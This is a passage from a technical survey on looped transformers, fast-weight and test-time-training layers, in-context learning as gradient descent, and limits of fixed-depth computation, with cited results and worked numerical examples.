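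A few tokens behave differently even in the stable models. Geiping and colleagues had noticed that some of Huginn's states orbit or keep sliding in one direction. Blayney and colleagues found this in about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens with no system prompt, and in 0.14% with a long prompt describing the assistant's character. They chose the detection thresholds by eye, so these figures are rough.

Oscillation can also delay settling. Suppose one part of the state changes sign and shrinks to 90% of its size at every loop, while the rest would halve at every loop on its own. The oscillating part needs 44 loops to shrink to 1% of its original size, and any part it feeds into will settle just as slowly, instead of in 7 loops. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, tested this in two recurrent puzzle solvers. When they removed the slow oscillation near a solution,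 the rest of the state settled sooner and the answer stayed the same. But in one of the solvers, suppressing the oscillation before the answer had stabilized hurt performance, so some of the oscillation that delays convergence seems to be part of the computation.

### A fixed point for every layer

When a loop settles, its layers still change the state, but each layer produces the same state on every pass. Suppose the first layer of a two-layer loop halves the state and the second adds 3. If the state starts at 6, the first layer changes it to 3 and the second changes it back to 6, so every pass repeats these values.

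Blayney and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Let B₁ and B₂ be the two layers and p a fixed point of the whole loop, so B₂(B₁(p)) = p. Applying B₁ to both sides gives B₁(B₂(B₁(p))) = B₁(p), so B₁(p) is a fixed point of the loop that starts with the second layer. The same argument works for any number of layers. In the stable models, the state traces a closed cycle, with a separate fixed point after each layer. Each layer's attention pattern also becomes nearly constant from loop to loop.

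The corrections made by individual layers therefore only have to cancel over a whole loop, together with the injected input and any fading of the old state. They don't have to shrink, so a looped model that has completely settled could fail the test used for ordinary networks, which checks whether corrections shrink.

### The linear stability condition

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, describe one loop with the equation

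hₜ₊₁ = A·hₜ + B·e + R(hₜ, e).

The matrix A determines how much of the old state carries over, B brings in the input, and R contains everything the attention and feed-forward layers add. The researchers first leave out R, because the remaining equation is linear and easy to analyse. If the state is a single number, the update is h → ah + be, which is a contraction when the absolute value of a is below 1. With a = 1, the state grows by be on each loop and never settles.

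When A is a matrix, the corresponding condition is that its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. The simplest form of injection adds e to the state, which makes the radius exactly 1. A learned matrix can have any radius. In test runs with a learned matrix and no normalization of the running state, Prairie and colleagues found that the radius was at least 1 in the runs that diverged and below 1 in those that converged.

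Parcae enforces the condition by making A diagonal and writing each diagonal entry as exp(−d), where d is a learned positive number, so each lies between 0 and 1. Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates tested. The unconstrained version trained successfully only at the lowest rate, and a version that normalized the running state did so only at the lowest two.

Blayney and colleagues measured a spectral radius of 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama, 0.45 in the retrofitted TinyLlama and 0.52 in the retrofitted OLMo-2. Huginn's was 0.24, but they caution that the equation doesn't hold for Huginn or Ouro, which normalize the running state. The low value therefore can't explain why Huginn settles.

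Even where the equation holds, the condition doesn't account for R. If every sublayer normalizes its input, as in Parcae, the size of R is limited, and a radius below 1 keeps the state from growing forever, but the state may still never settle. For example, x → 0.5x − 3·tanh(x) carries over only half the state and adds a correction no larger than 3, but it ends up alternating between about 1.915 and −1.915 from almost any starting point.

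The best evidence that the radius matters comes from an experiment by Blayney and colleagues, who replaced A with a single number and trained small Parcae models with values from 0.25 to 1, using up to 16 loops. When the model with a value of 1 ran for more than 16 loops, its state kept growing and its predictions got worse. Both stayed stable with a value of 0.25.

### Stages that repeat in every loop

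If all layers did the same refining job, the layers within a loop should behave alike. Blayney and colleagues compared these layers using a mixing score, which measures how widely a layer's attention spreads over earlier tokens. It is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and 1 if it is spread evenly. They correlated the pattern of scores across one loop, including any opening and closing layers, with the pattern across all the layers of an ordinary transformer.

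The correlation was 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae (compared with a Parcae model trained with a single loop), 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn. So in the first three models, each loop repeats something like the stages of inference that Lad and colleagues described in ordinary models. The retrofitted Llama inherited its stages from the original model, but Ouro and Parcae developed theirs while training with loops.

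Blayney and colleagues think Huginn lacks these stages because its frequent normalization prevents a few coordinates from becoming extremely large. To test this, they switched off the feed-forward layer that produces such coordinates in the retrofitted Llama, and its stages no longer resembled those of the ordinary model.

Ouro shows most clearly that the layers don't all refine one prediction. It has no layers after the repeated block, so the block has to produce the prediction itself. In later loops, the accuracy of the logit lens falls over the block's first layers and rises again towards the end. The early layers convert the state out of the form that the output layer can use, and the later layers convert it back. The prediction may still improve from one loop to the next.

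So if these models refine an estimate, the loop as a whole does it, and the layers inside the loop perform different functions. The evidence for refinement across loops is mixed too. In Huginn, simple probes for the right answer to multiple-choice questions became much more accurate over about the first ten loops and then levelled off. But Blayney and colleagues found that the decoded predictions did not become meaningfully less uncertain from loop to loop in the models they studied.

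### Tokens that settle at different times

Different tokens in a looped model settle at different loops. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) followed individual tokens in a model they trained with Huginn's design, but with only 100 million weights and an average of 5 loops in training. They counted a token as settled once its state changed by less than 2% in every later loop, up to loop 32. All but two of the 13,709 tokens in eight texts met this criterion.

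Tokens settled after very different numbers of loops, and their position in the text explained little of the variation. The rank correlation between position and settling time was 0.14 overall and ranged from −0.10 to 0.47 in individual texts. Some tokens settled while earlier tokens they could attend to were still changing, which is possible only if those changes hardly affected them. Geiping and colleagues saw the released Huginn converge especially slowly on the key words of a question.

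A change of 2% per loop doesn't guarantee that the state is close to a fixed point, because many small steps can add up. But in a longer run of the small model, the typical change had fallen to 0.33% by loop 64, about the size of the rounding error in its number format.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether earlier tokens settle by reusing their stored information across loops. Attention needs stored information about every earlier token, and a looped model normally stores a separate set for each loop, so memory use and the time needed to produce a token grow with the number of loops (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). If earlier tokens have settled, the set from the final loop should work for every loop. In a model with 1.6 billion weights, trained with a varying number of loops, using only the final set raised accuracy on GSM8K from 44.4% to 47.6%. In a model always trained with five loops, it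 lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 21.2%. Huang and colleagues cite a similar contrast between Huginn, which tolerates this change, and Ouro, which doesn't.

With the full memory, the model that failed this test did better than the other at five loops. Settling can therefore reduce accuracy, because a model that always runs five loops can learn to do something different in each.

Huang and colleagues found that changing only how many loops the training gradient passes through can make a model settle. They trained small models with exactly five loops and then ran them for 64. When the gradient passed back through all five loops, perplexity rose from 20.6 at five loops to 26.1 at 64. When it passed through only the last two, perplexity barely rose, from 22.3 to 22.7. They explain that the shorter gradient trains the last loops to produce a good prediction from whatever state they receive, which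 favours states that further loops do not change. In a model without input injection, the same method raised perplexity at five loops from 39.9 to 1,046, because training the model to settle erased the input.

### Repeating layers that never trained to repeat

Chen and colleagues repeated the middle layers of ordinary transformers without retraining. Plain repetition lowered scores, while repeating the layers with smaller steps raised them slightly, and the gap grew with more repetitions. Six plain repetitions cut one model's average score on 16 tasks by 17.7 points, to 37.9%. With smaller steps, scores stayed stable for up to 24 repetitions.

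That stability is weak evidence that the layers are small steps of one convergent process. As the steps get smaller, the method's result approaches the solution of a differential equation at time one, so it stops changing for any reasonably smooth function, whether or not the equation has a fixed point.

Smaller steps also don't necessarily produce a better input for the later layers. Chen and colleagues illustrated their idea with a tiny network whose test error was normally 0.015. Plain repetition raised the error to 2.88, and two half-steps still raised it to 0.36.

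In real models, the method raised scores by more than 0.3 points in 27 of 45 tests and left another 12 within 0.3 points of the original. Chen and colleagues also tried several techniques that speed up convergence to a fixed point, including Anderson acceleration. None reliably did better, which suggests to them that the middle layers are not a contraction in any useful sense.

Repetition also changed the routing in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward units. After one repetition, the state was different enough that the router sent tokens to different units, so the repeated layers no longer applied the same function. Repeating each layer separately, with its routing held fixed, worked better.

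The retrofitted models begin with the same kind of layers, but they have input injection and further training with many loops, and their repeated blocks settle. Ordinary middle layers are therefore a good starting point for a repeated rule, but they don't already act as one.

### Whether extra loops improve the answer

Huginn's accuracy rises a great deal as it runs more loops, up to the number it normally uses in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score about 25% on the first three tests and 50% on WinoGrande.

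| Test | 1 loop | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, science questions | 34.9 | 57.2 | 66.1 | 68.4 | 69.9 |
| SciQ, science questions | 47.1 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 23.6 | 23.3 | 24.9 | 29.2 | 31.4 |
| WinoGrande, pronoun reference | 49.4 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 59.4 |

Small differences between columns may not be meaningful, because the paper seems to mix two scoring methods. On another test, HellaSwag, the score in its table jumps from 48.7% at 16 loops to 65.2% at 32, although according to the text it is near its peak after 8 loops.

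On GSM8K, with written reasoning, Huginn solved none of the problems with one loop and 34.8% with 32. Low scores at one loop don't show that Huginn starts with a rough answer and improves it, because training rarely used just one loop, so the closing layers had little training on such early states.

The number of useful loops also depends on the prompt. On the harder ARC questions, accuracy levelled off after 8–12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra loops to extract information from the examples.

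Parcae's gains level off sooner. In a version with 140 million weights, the average score on a core set of tests rose from 7.5 with one loop to 13.5 with four, but only to 14.0 with eight. Prairie and colleagues describe the benefit of further loops as an exponential decay towards a limit.

Running a model for more loops than it usually ran in training can still help with some tasks. Huang and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained with five loops on average, solved 44.4% of GSM8K problems with 5 loops and 50.4% with 16 or 32. Its perplexity on ordinary text hardly changed, from 3.09 to 3.08. Extra loops can also improve the accuracy of answers while making the average loss on text worse. In a variant that learned how often to train at each depth, GSM8K accuracy rose from 50.4% to 52.2% between 5 and 32 loops, but perplexity also rose, from 3.05 to 3.16.

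Ouro gets worse when it runs for more loops than in training, according to results that Blayney and colleagues cite. Huginn's accuracy stays level or improves with these extra loops. For most tasks, the main benefit of settling is that extra loops do no harm, whereas the recurrent puzzle solvers gained much more from extra steps.

Repeating a block can still substitute for some additional layers. Huang and colleagues compared their looped model, which runs twelve blocks in total but has only four distinct sets of block weights, with two ordinary transformers. The one with four blocks solved 7.2% of GSM8K problems, and the one with twelve solved 48.8%. The looped model solved 47.6% with a third as many block weights as the larger model and about the same training computation. It predicted text less well, with a perplexity of 3.10, compared with 2.89 for the twelve-block transformer.

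However, loops have not replaced written reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that when Huginn answers GSM8K problems without writing out its steps, its accuracy stays far below what it reaches with written steps, even with more loops. The paper also found little evidence that the loops carry out those steps internally, though its methods could have missed this.

All of these results come from fairly small research models. Huginn, the largest of the four that Blayney and colleagues compared, has 3.5 billion weights. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists more than a dozen looped designs in the research literature. None of these studies examines the internal design of a large commercial model, so they don't show whether any such model uses loops.

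## Layers built as optimizers: fast weights and test-time training

A looped model is trained on its final prediction, with no specified quantity for each loop to reduce. Some other layers, by contrast, keep a matrix W and update it at every token by a step of gradient descent on an error that the designer chose. W is part of the network's running state, and researchers call it the layer's fast weights because it changes during a forward pass, while the ordinary weights stay fixed.

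### Writing to a matrix

From each token, the layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q, as attention does. W serves as a memory, so multiplying it by k should give back v. Linear attention, which is attention without the softmax function, stores a pair by addition:

W ← W + vkᵀ.

The entry of vkᵀ in row i and column j is the i-th number of v times the j-th number of k. The layer's output is Wq, which equals the sum of all stored values, each multiplied by the dot product k · q of its key and the query.

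If the keys all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, every value comes back exactly. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, so in a long text the keys overlap and the values mix. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, therefore replaced addition with the delta rule, an error-correcting rule from 1960. The error in recalling v from k is

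E(W) = ½|Wk − v|².

Raising the entry of W in row i and column j changes the i-th number of Wk by k's j-th number times as much. The gradient of E is therefore (Wk − v)kᵀ, and a gradient step of size b is

W ← W − b(Wk − v)kᵀ.

When W is still zero and b = 1, this is the same as addition. Later, the rule also subtracts what W already returns for the key.

Suppose a layer with b = 1 starts at W = 0 and receives two key-value pairs. After the first, k = (1, 0) with v = (2, 1), the additive rule and the delta rule both give W the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0). The second pair is k = (0.6, 0.8) with v = (0, 1). W returns (1.2, 0.6) for this key, so the error Wk − v is (1.2, −0.4). The additive rule adds vkᵀ to W regardless of the error, while the delta rule subtracts (1.2, −0.4)kᵀ from W.

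| Rule | Rows of W after both writes | Recall from first key (target 2, 1) | Recall from second key (target 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | (2, 0), (1.6, 0.8) | (2, 1.6) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Delta rule | (1.28, −0.96), (1.24, 0.32) | (1.28, 1.24) | (0, 1) |
| Exact fit | (2, −1.5), (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |

The delta rule fits the newest pair exactly but adds error to the older one. If the same two pairs kept alternating, each write would shrink the remaining error to 60% of its previous size (0.6 is the dot product of the keys), and W would converge to an exact fit for both. In real text, new pairs keep arriving, so W has no fixed point to converge to.

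Each write multiplies the error on the current pair by 1 − b|k|². With a key of length 1 and b between 0 and 1, the error can't grow. With a key of length 2 and b = 1, it triples and changes sign, which is why *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists normalized keys as a requirement for stability.

Many versions also multiply W by a forget factor below 1 at every token, so a disturbance to W fades. With a factor of 0.99, at most 37% of it remains after 100 tokens. The stored pairs fade too, so W loses information as it recovers.

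### From fast weights to test-time training

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed fast weights of this kind in the early 1990s. A slow network, trained by gradient descent, changed the weights of a second, fast network, in one version by adding products of two vectors. Schlag and colleagues showed that linear attention does the same thing, apart from normalization.

The delta rule is harder to run on modern chips because each write depends on the one before. According to *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026), DeltaNet introduced a parallel training algorithm in 2024, and Gated DeltaNet added a forget factor. Widely used models now include Gated DeltaNet. In Qwen3.5, three quarters of the layers use it instead of full attention (*What Broke & Why*).

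Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, generalized the idea by replacing the matrix with any small model f that has weights W. For each token x, their test-time training layer takes a gradient step on

ℓ(W; x) = |f(Kx; W) − Vx|²

and then outputs f(Qx; W). Ordinary training sets the matrices K, V and Q, which determine what the inner model has to learn from each token. There are thus two nested learning problems: an outer one that runs once, before anyone uses the network, and an inner one that starts afresh with every text.

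Linear attention is the special case where f is a matrix that starts at zero and every gradient is computed at that starting point. The error for each pair is then −v, the gradient is −2vkᵀ, and a step of size ½ adds vkᵀ. So linear attention also takes gradient steps, but it computes every error as if the memory were still empty. *DeltaTTT* (2026) makes the same distinction, with DeltaNet as the serial version and linear attention as the parallel version with a fixed starting point.

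Sun and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Over contexts of 32,000 tokens, the models kept getting better at predicting later tokens, as transformers do, while Mamba, a recurrent language model, stopped improving after 16,000. The version with a two-layer network as its inner model ran slowly.

Later designs are attempts to fit such layers into existing models. *Select-TTT* (2026) identifies two obstacles: most test-time training layers need pretraining from scratch, and updating fast weights one token at a time makes poor use of parallel hardware. It builds on In-Place TTT, which uses part of a transformer's existing feed-forward layers as fast weights and updates them in chunks. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) instead changes the inner target. Its fast weights are trained to predict the layer's state at the next position, which is closer to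 what a language model has to do than recalling a value from a key.

### Titans and MesaNet

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, used a small network M as the memory and added momentum and forgetting to the gradient step:

S ← ηS − θ∇ℓ(M),  M ← (1 − α)M + S.

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise", because it is large when the memory recalls a value badly. S carries over some surprise from earlier tokens, so the memory keeps writing for a while after an unexpected event. The inner loss no longer has to fall at every step, since part of each write comes from earlier pairs and may worsen recall of the current one. They report results for models of up to 760 million weights and contexts of more than 2 million tokens. But *Titans Revisited* (2025) found the results difficult to reproduce, because the original paper came without code and left several design choices open.

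In all of these layers a gradient step concerns the latest token or chunk. *ATLAS* (2025) fits its memory to a whole window of recent context. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, went further and fitted a matrix to all the pairs so far. Leaving out the forget factors, their layer finds the W that minimizes

½ Σᵢ |Wkᵢ − vᵢ|² + a penalty on large entries of W.

Two running sums, G = Σ vkᵀ and H = Σ kkᵀ, are enough to compute the best W without storing every pair. The best W is G(H + Λ)⁻¹, where the matrix Λ sets the strength of the penalty. Linear attention stores G, and the inverse corrects for overlap between the keys. In the two-pair example, G has rows (2, 0) and (1.6, 0.8), and H has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Without a penalty, the best W is GH⁻¹, which is the exact fit in the table.

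MesaNet needs only the product (H + Λ)⁻¹q, which it computes with conjugate gradient, a standard iterative solver. Each step lowers a known quadratic function with a single minimum, so the computation converges. Von Oswald and colleagues trained with 30 steps. When they instead let the solver stop at a set tolerance, it took about 9 steps on average, with no loss in performance.

They compared the layers in otherwise identical models with a billion weights. Recall is the average accuracy on tasks that require finding information in the prompt.

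| Layer | Write | Perplexity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | Addition, with forgetting | 10.99 | 39.6% |
| DeltaNet | One gradient step | 11.01 | 40.5% |
| Gated DeltaNet | One gradient step, with forgetting | 10.89 | 39.5% |
| MesaNet | Least squares, nearly solved | 10.83 | 41.8% |

With zero solver steps, MesaNet reduces to gated linear attention, so comparing the first and last rows gives a fairly direct measure of what solving the inner problem adds. The gain is consistent but small, and each solver step requires extra computation. An ordinary transformer, which keeps every pair instead of compressing them, reached 52.3% on recall.

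### One gradient step per layer

Test-time training layers iterate across tokens, updating W from one token to the next, but each token passes through the layer only once. MesaNet also iterates within a layer while processing a single token. Neither kind of iteration implies that anything improves from layer to layer.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how the iteration could run across depth instead. They wanted to explain in-context learning, the ability of a trained transformer to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Their prompts contain N examples of an unknown linear function, with input xᵢ and output yᵢ in the same token, and then a new input x whose output slot is zero.

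For a linear model W with loss (1/2N) Σ |Wxᵢ − yᵢ|², one gradient step from W = 0 gives ΔW = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ, where η is the step size. The model's prediction for the new input is then

ΔW·x = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

This is linear attention, with the inputs as keys and queries and the outputs as values. The same layer replaces each example's output yᵢ with the remaining error, yᵢ − ΔW·xᵢ. The next layer can start from W = 0 again and fit only that error, so the network never has to store W. The layer applies the same subtraction to the new token, so that token's slot holds the negative of the prediction, and the readout flips the sign.

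Take the function y = 2x, the examples x = 1 and x = 2, the new input x = 3, and a step size of 0.2:

| | Start | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to explain at x = 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Left to explain at x = 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Implied model, W | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Prediction at x = 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 |

Here every layer improves one estimate and cuts a stated loss to a quarter of its previous value. But the network doesn't correct an error introduced into its prediction. If someone changes the prediction after layer 1 from 3 to 3.5, the later layers still add 1.5, 0.75 and so on, and the prediction approaches 6.5 instead of 6. The error stays in the new token's slot because the layers compute their corrections from the examples alone. A stack of layers can therefore carry out gradient descent exactly and still respond to a changed prediction as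 the network of constants does.

### The match with trained networks

Von Oswald and colleagues also tested whether training produces the constructed weights. They trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks with ten examples each, and its weights matched the construction apart from a rescaling. Averaging the trained and constructed weights left the loss unchanged, and the two layers did equally well on inputs outside the training range. When they applied the trained layer repeatedly, with somewhat smaller steps, the loss fell just as it did for repeated gradient descent, a much better result than researchers got by rerunning the last block of image classifiers.

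However, a single linear attention layer can do little other than take a gradient step. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best such layer for this task takes one gradient step, with a fixed matrix rescaling the gradient. So the match between the trained layer and gradient descent mainly shows that training found the optimum.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each layer, to even out how much they vary in different directions. For five layers with separate weights, the variant and the trained network behaved almost identically after they tuned two numbers per layer, but averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the loss. The agreement was weaker with softmax attention and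 normalization. They expected their account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in large models.

These networks were trained on exactly the kind of task they were tested on. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues later trained transformers to predict the next state of simulated physical-style systems, in which an unknown matrix usually turns each state into the next (*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, 2023). These transformers weren't given the input–output pairs that their later layers need, so the first attention layer learned to construct them by copying the previous state into the current token. From the second layer on, linear attention could replace softmax attention with little loss when the states had enough dimensions.

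The deeper the layer, the more accurately simple probes could read both the next state and a version of the current state corrected for overlap between past states, much like (H + Λ)⁻¹q in MesaNet. A seven-layer transformer had almost the same error at each context length as seven steps of an algorithm that combines this correction with gradient descent. The agreement is more impressive because the researchers had tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not to imitate the transformer.

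The copying also explains a mistake these networks make on ordinary regression examples. The first layer pairs every token with its neighbour, so it also pairs each output with the next, unrelated input. As the researchers added examples, performance got worse before it improved, and a least-squares program that used the same false pairs showed the same pattern. This is good evidence for the first part of the mechanism. The probes are weaker evidence for the second part, because any method that approaches the right answer over several layers would make that answer easier to read.

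### Newton's method and the dispute over language models

Other algorithms approach the same answer faster than gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions after successive layers with those of an iterative form of Newton's method, which finds the inverse of a matrix. For a single number a, the method repeatedly replaces an estimate m with m(2 − am). The estimate approaches 1/a, and each step squares its relative error. Three steps reduce a relative error of 0.5 to 0.0039, while gradient descent that halves the error at each step would need seven.

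In their trained transformers, each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton steps, far more than one gradient step per layer could achieve. But their proof that transformers can run Newton's method allows only about one step per layer, and the construction in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses two linear attention layers for one step of matrix inversion. The trained layers therefore match the rate of progress of Newton's method, but it isn't clear that they follow either construction. The variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues needed for deep networks also corrects for curvature, so the gradient descent and Newton accounts are more similar than their names suggest.

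*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) points to evidence that transformers trained on in-context regression fail when the distribution of prompts changes, whereas a real least-squares routine would not. This is a strong objection to the claim that they solve least squares in general, but a weaker one to the claim that they run gradient descent with a fixed step size, which fails in the same way. In the example with y = 2x, tripling the inputs to 3 and 6 makes each step multiply the error by −3.5, so the predictions diverge.

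For real language models the evidence is much thinner. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that GPT models learn from a prompt by a kind of implicit fine-tuning, and reported that the two behave alike on real tasks. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, disputed this, mostly with tests on LLaMA-7B. They raised several objections:

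- The regression networks trained on series of examples from one kind of task, while language models train on ordinary text.
- In the 2022 construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size. The real matrices are far less sparse.
- Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but reordering the examples in a prompt changes a language model's answer.
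- Fine-tuning on the examples and placing them in the prompt changed the model's output probabilities in different ways.

The sparsity objection is the least convincing. Only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and even those need not be sparse if the model stores its features in rotated coordinates. Order sensitivity rules out batch gradient descent, but not rules that learn from one example at a time, such as the delta rule, which favours whichever pair comes last. The comparison with fine-tuning is direct evidence against Dai and colleagues' account. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent on a small model inside the activations, which need not resemble changes to the language model's own weights. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis. More recent work such as *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the gradient-descent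 account to classification, again with the word "may" in its title.

### Descent that researchers can check

This dispute doesn't arise for layers with built-in fast weights, because the designer writes down the inner objective, as in OptNet. Researchers can therefore measure the objective as the layer runs instead of guessing it from probes. Sun and colleagues did this in a model with 125 million weights. On average, each gradient step lowered the inner loss on the current token, and the updated W outperformed the starting W by a growing margin as the text went on, though the loss never reached zero. The layer computes this loss from the text it has already read, whereas the training loss depends on the correct answer.

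Measured descent still leaves open whether the descent is what makes the layer useful. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, argue that in many designs it isn't. They took LaCT, a test-time training layer that writes in large chunks, and gave it more inner gradient steps after training. The inner loss fell, but the language model got worse. They also tried changing the design:

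| Version of LaCT | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 |
| Gradient ascent instead of descent | 16.19 |
| Keys used in place of queries | 16.18 |
| Only the last inner matrix changes | 15.93 |
| Simplified to standard linear attention | 16.80 |

Liu and colleagues retrained a test-time training model with gradient ascent in its inner loop, which makes recall worse at every step, and it did slightly better than the original. They conclude that such layers mix information from earlier tokens rather than storing and retrieving it. They also prove that if the inner model's last layer is a plain matrix, its output has the form used in linear attention, a starting matrix plus a sum of products of keys and values.

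The damage from extra inner steps is the easiest result to reconcile with the idea that these layers learn. The rest of the network was trained with a certain number of steps, and changing that number gives it inputs unlike those it was trained on, as Liu and colleagues note. Repeating the blocks of ordinary language models hurts performance for a similar reason. In MesaNet, which is trained with the solver in place throughout, solving the inner problem well helps a little.

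The result with gradient ascent depends on LaCT's inner loss, which is −f(k) · v. Its gradient with respect to the inner model's output is −v regardless of what the memory already holds, so the layer never corrects an error. Like the energy of residual attention, this loss has no minimum. Gradient ascent writes −v instead of v, and the outer training can undo this by reversing the sign of the values. It could not do so with a squared error, because ascent would add to what W already returns for a key instead of subtracting from it, whatever the sign of v.

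The theorem covers squared errors, but the "value" in the sum is then b(v − Wk), which depends on all earlier writes. In the two-pair example, the delta rule's second write adds (−1.2, 0.4)kᵀ. This is both linear attention with the value (−1.2, 0.4) and a correction of the memory's error. The theorem doesn't directly apply to the layers that Sun and colleagues built, because those layers normalize the output of the last inner matrix.

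Sun and colleagues' ablation is the better test for layers with a squared error. In one version, they computed all the gradients for a text of 2,048 tokens at the starting W, so no write depended on earlier ones. When they instead recomputed the gradients from the updated W every 16 tokens, perplexity fell from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest improvement of any change they made.

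## What a fixed number of layers can and cannot compute

In the worked example of in-context regression, three layers of gradient descent brought the prediction to 5.25, when the right answer was 6. Each layer performed its step correctly, but there were too few layers. A fourth would have given 5.625, and ten would have given 5.994. How much such a shortfall matters depends on the input and on the method the layers carry out.

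### Easy and hard inputs

Suppose every layer takes one gradient step on the loss ½(x² + ky²), where k is at least 1. The gradient is (x, ky), so a step of size s multiplies x by 1 − s and y by 1 − ks. Small steps barely move x, while large steps make y overshoot. The best compromise is s = 2/(k + 1), which shrinks the error in both coordinates by the factor

(k − 1)/(k + 1).

Here k is the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The same factor applies to quadratic losses with more variables.

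| Condition number | Factor per step | Error left after 32 steps | Steps needed to leave 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.16% | 23 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 53% | 231 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 94% | 2,303 |

A 32-layer network that worked this way would nearly solve the problem with k = 10 but make little progress on the one with k = 1,000. In both cases, it would stop after layer 32 and give an answer.

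In regression, the prompt determines the condition number k. If the examples have inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), k is 1. If the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 0.9), k is about 1,450, because inputs this similar provide little information about each coordinate's separate effect.

The table also uses the best step size for each problem, whereas a trained network may have to use one step size for all prompts. If the steepest curvature is always 1, a step size of 1 is safe. After 32 steps of that size, 3% of the error in the flattest direction remains for k = 10, and 97% for k = 1,000. When k = 1,000, each step removes only a thousandth of the remaining error in that direction, so the state can look settled while most of that error remains.

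The iterative form of Newton's method needs far fewer steps than gradient descent because it squares the remaining error factor at each step. Starting from the same step size, t Newton steps reduce the error by the same factor as 2ᵗ gradient steps. Twelve Newton steps therefore equal 4,096 gradient steps and leave 0.03% of the initial error for k = 1,000. With two attention layers per step, as in the construction by Giannou and colleagues, they would fit into about 24 layers. The 94% in the table is therefore a limit of gradient descent, and a 32-layer network that used another method could do much better on the same problem.

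### Following a chain of pointers

The same kind of doubling works on problems that seem to require solving one step at a time. Suppose each box in a row contains the number of a box, and the task is to start at box 9 and follow the numbers to the end. Box 9 points to 7, 7 to 6, 6 to 4, 4 to 3, 3 to 1, and 1 to itself.

A network that follows one pointer per layer needs five layers. Alternatively, every box can look up its own target at the same time and copy what it finds there:

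| Box | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the doubling method, each pointer covers one hop at the start, then two, four and eight after successive layers. With 32 layers, following one hop per layer reaches 32 hops, while doubling reaches about 4.3 billion. Attention suits these lookups because it works on all positions in parallel. But in most language models it has access only to earlier positions, so doubling works there only when the pointers lead backwards through the text.

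A pointer network that runs out of layers may have box 6 or box 3, neither of which approximates box 1, whereas a regression network that stops gradient descent early has an answer with some error left. The pointer network's intermediate results are necessary for reaching the answer but aren't estimates of it, so a network can make good use of many layers without refining anything.

Where a network stores facts also limits what it can compute. To name the mother of a song's singer, it has to identify the singer before it can look up the mother. If it stores facts about mothers only in layers 10 to 20 but doesn't identify the singer until layer 25, it fails, even though its weights contain both facts and it has plenty of layers left. Doubling doesn't help, because the singer's name isn't in the prompt, so no other position can start the lookup from it. Running the same layers again would help,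 and so would writing down the name.

### What theorems say about constant depth

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a limit on what transformers can compute, whatever method their layers use. If a transformer's number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer, and it stores each number in a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length, then every problem it can solve belongs to a complexity class called TC0.

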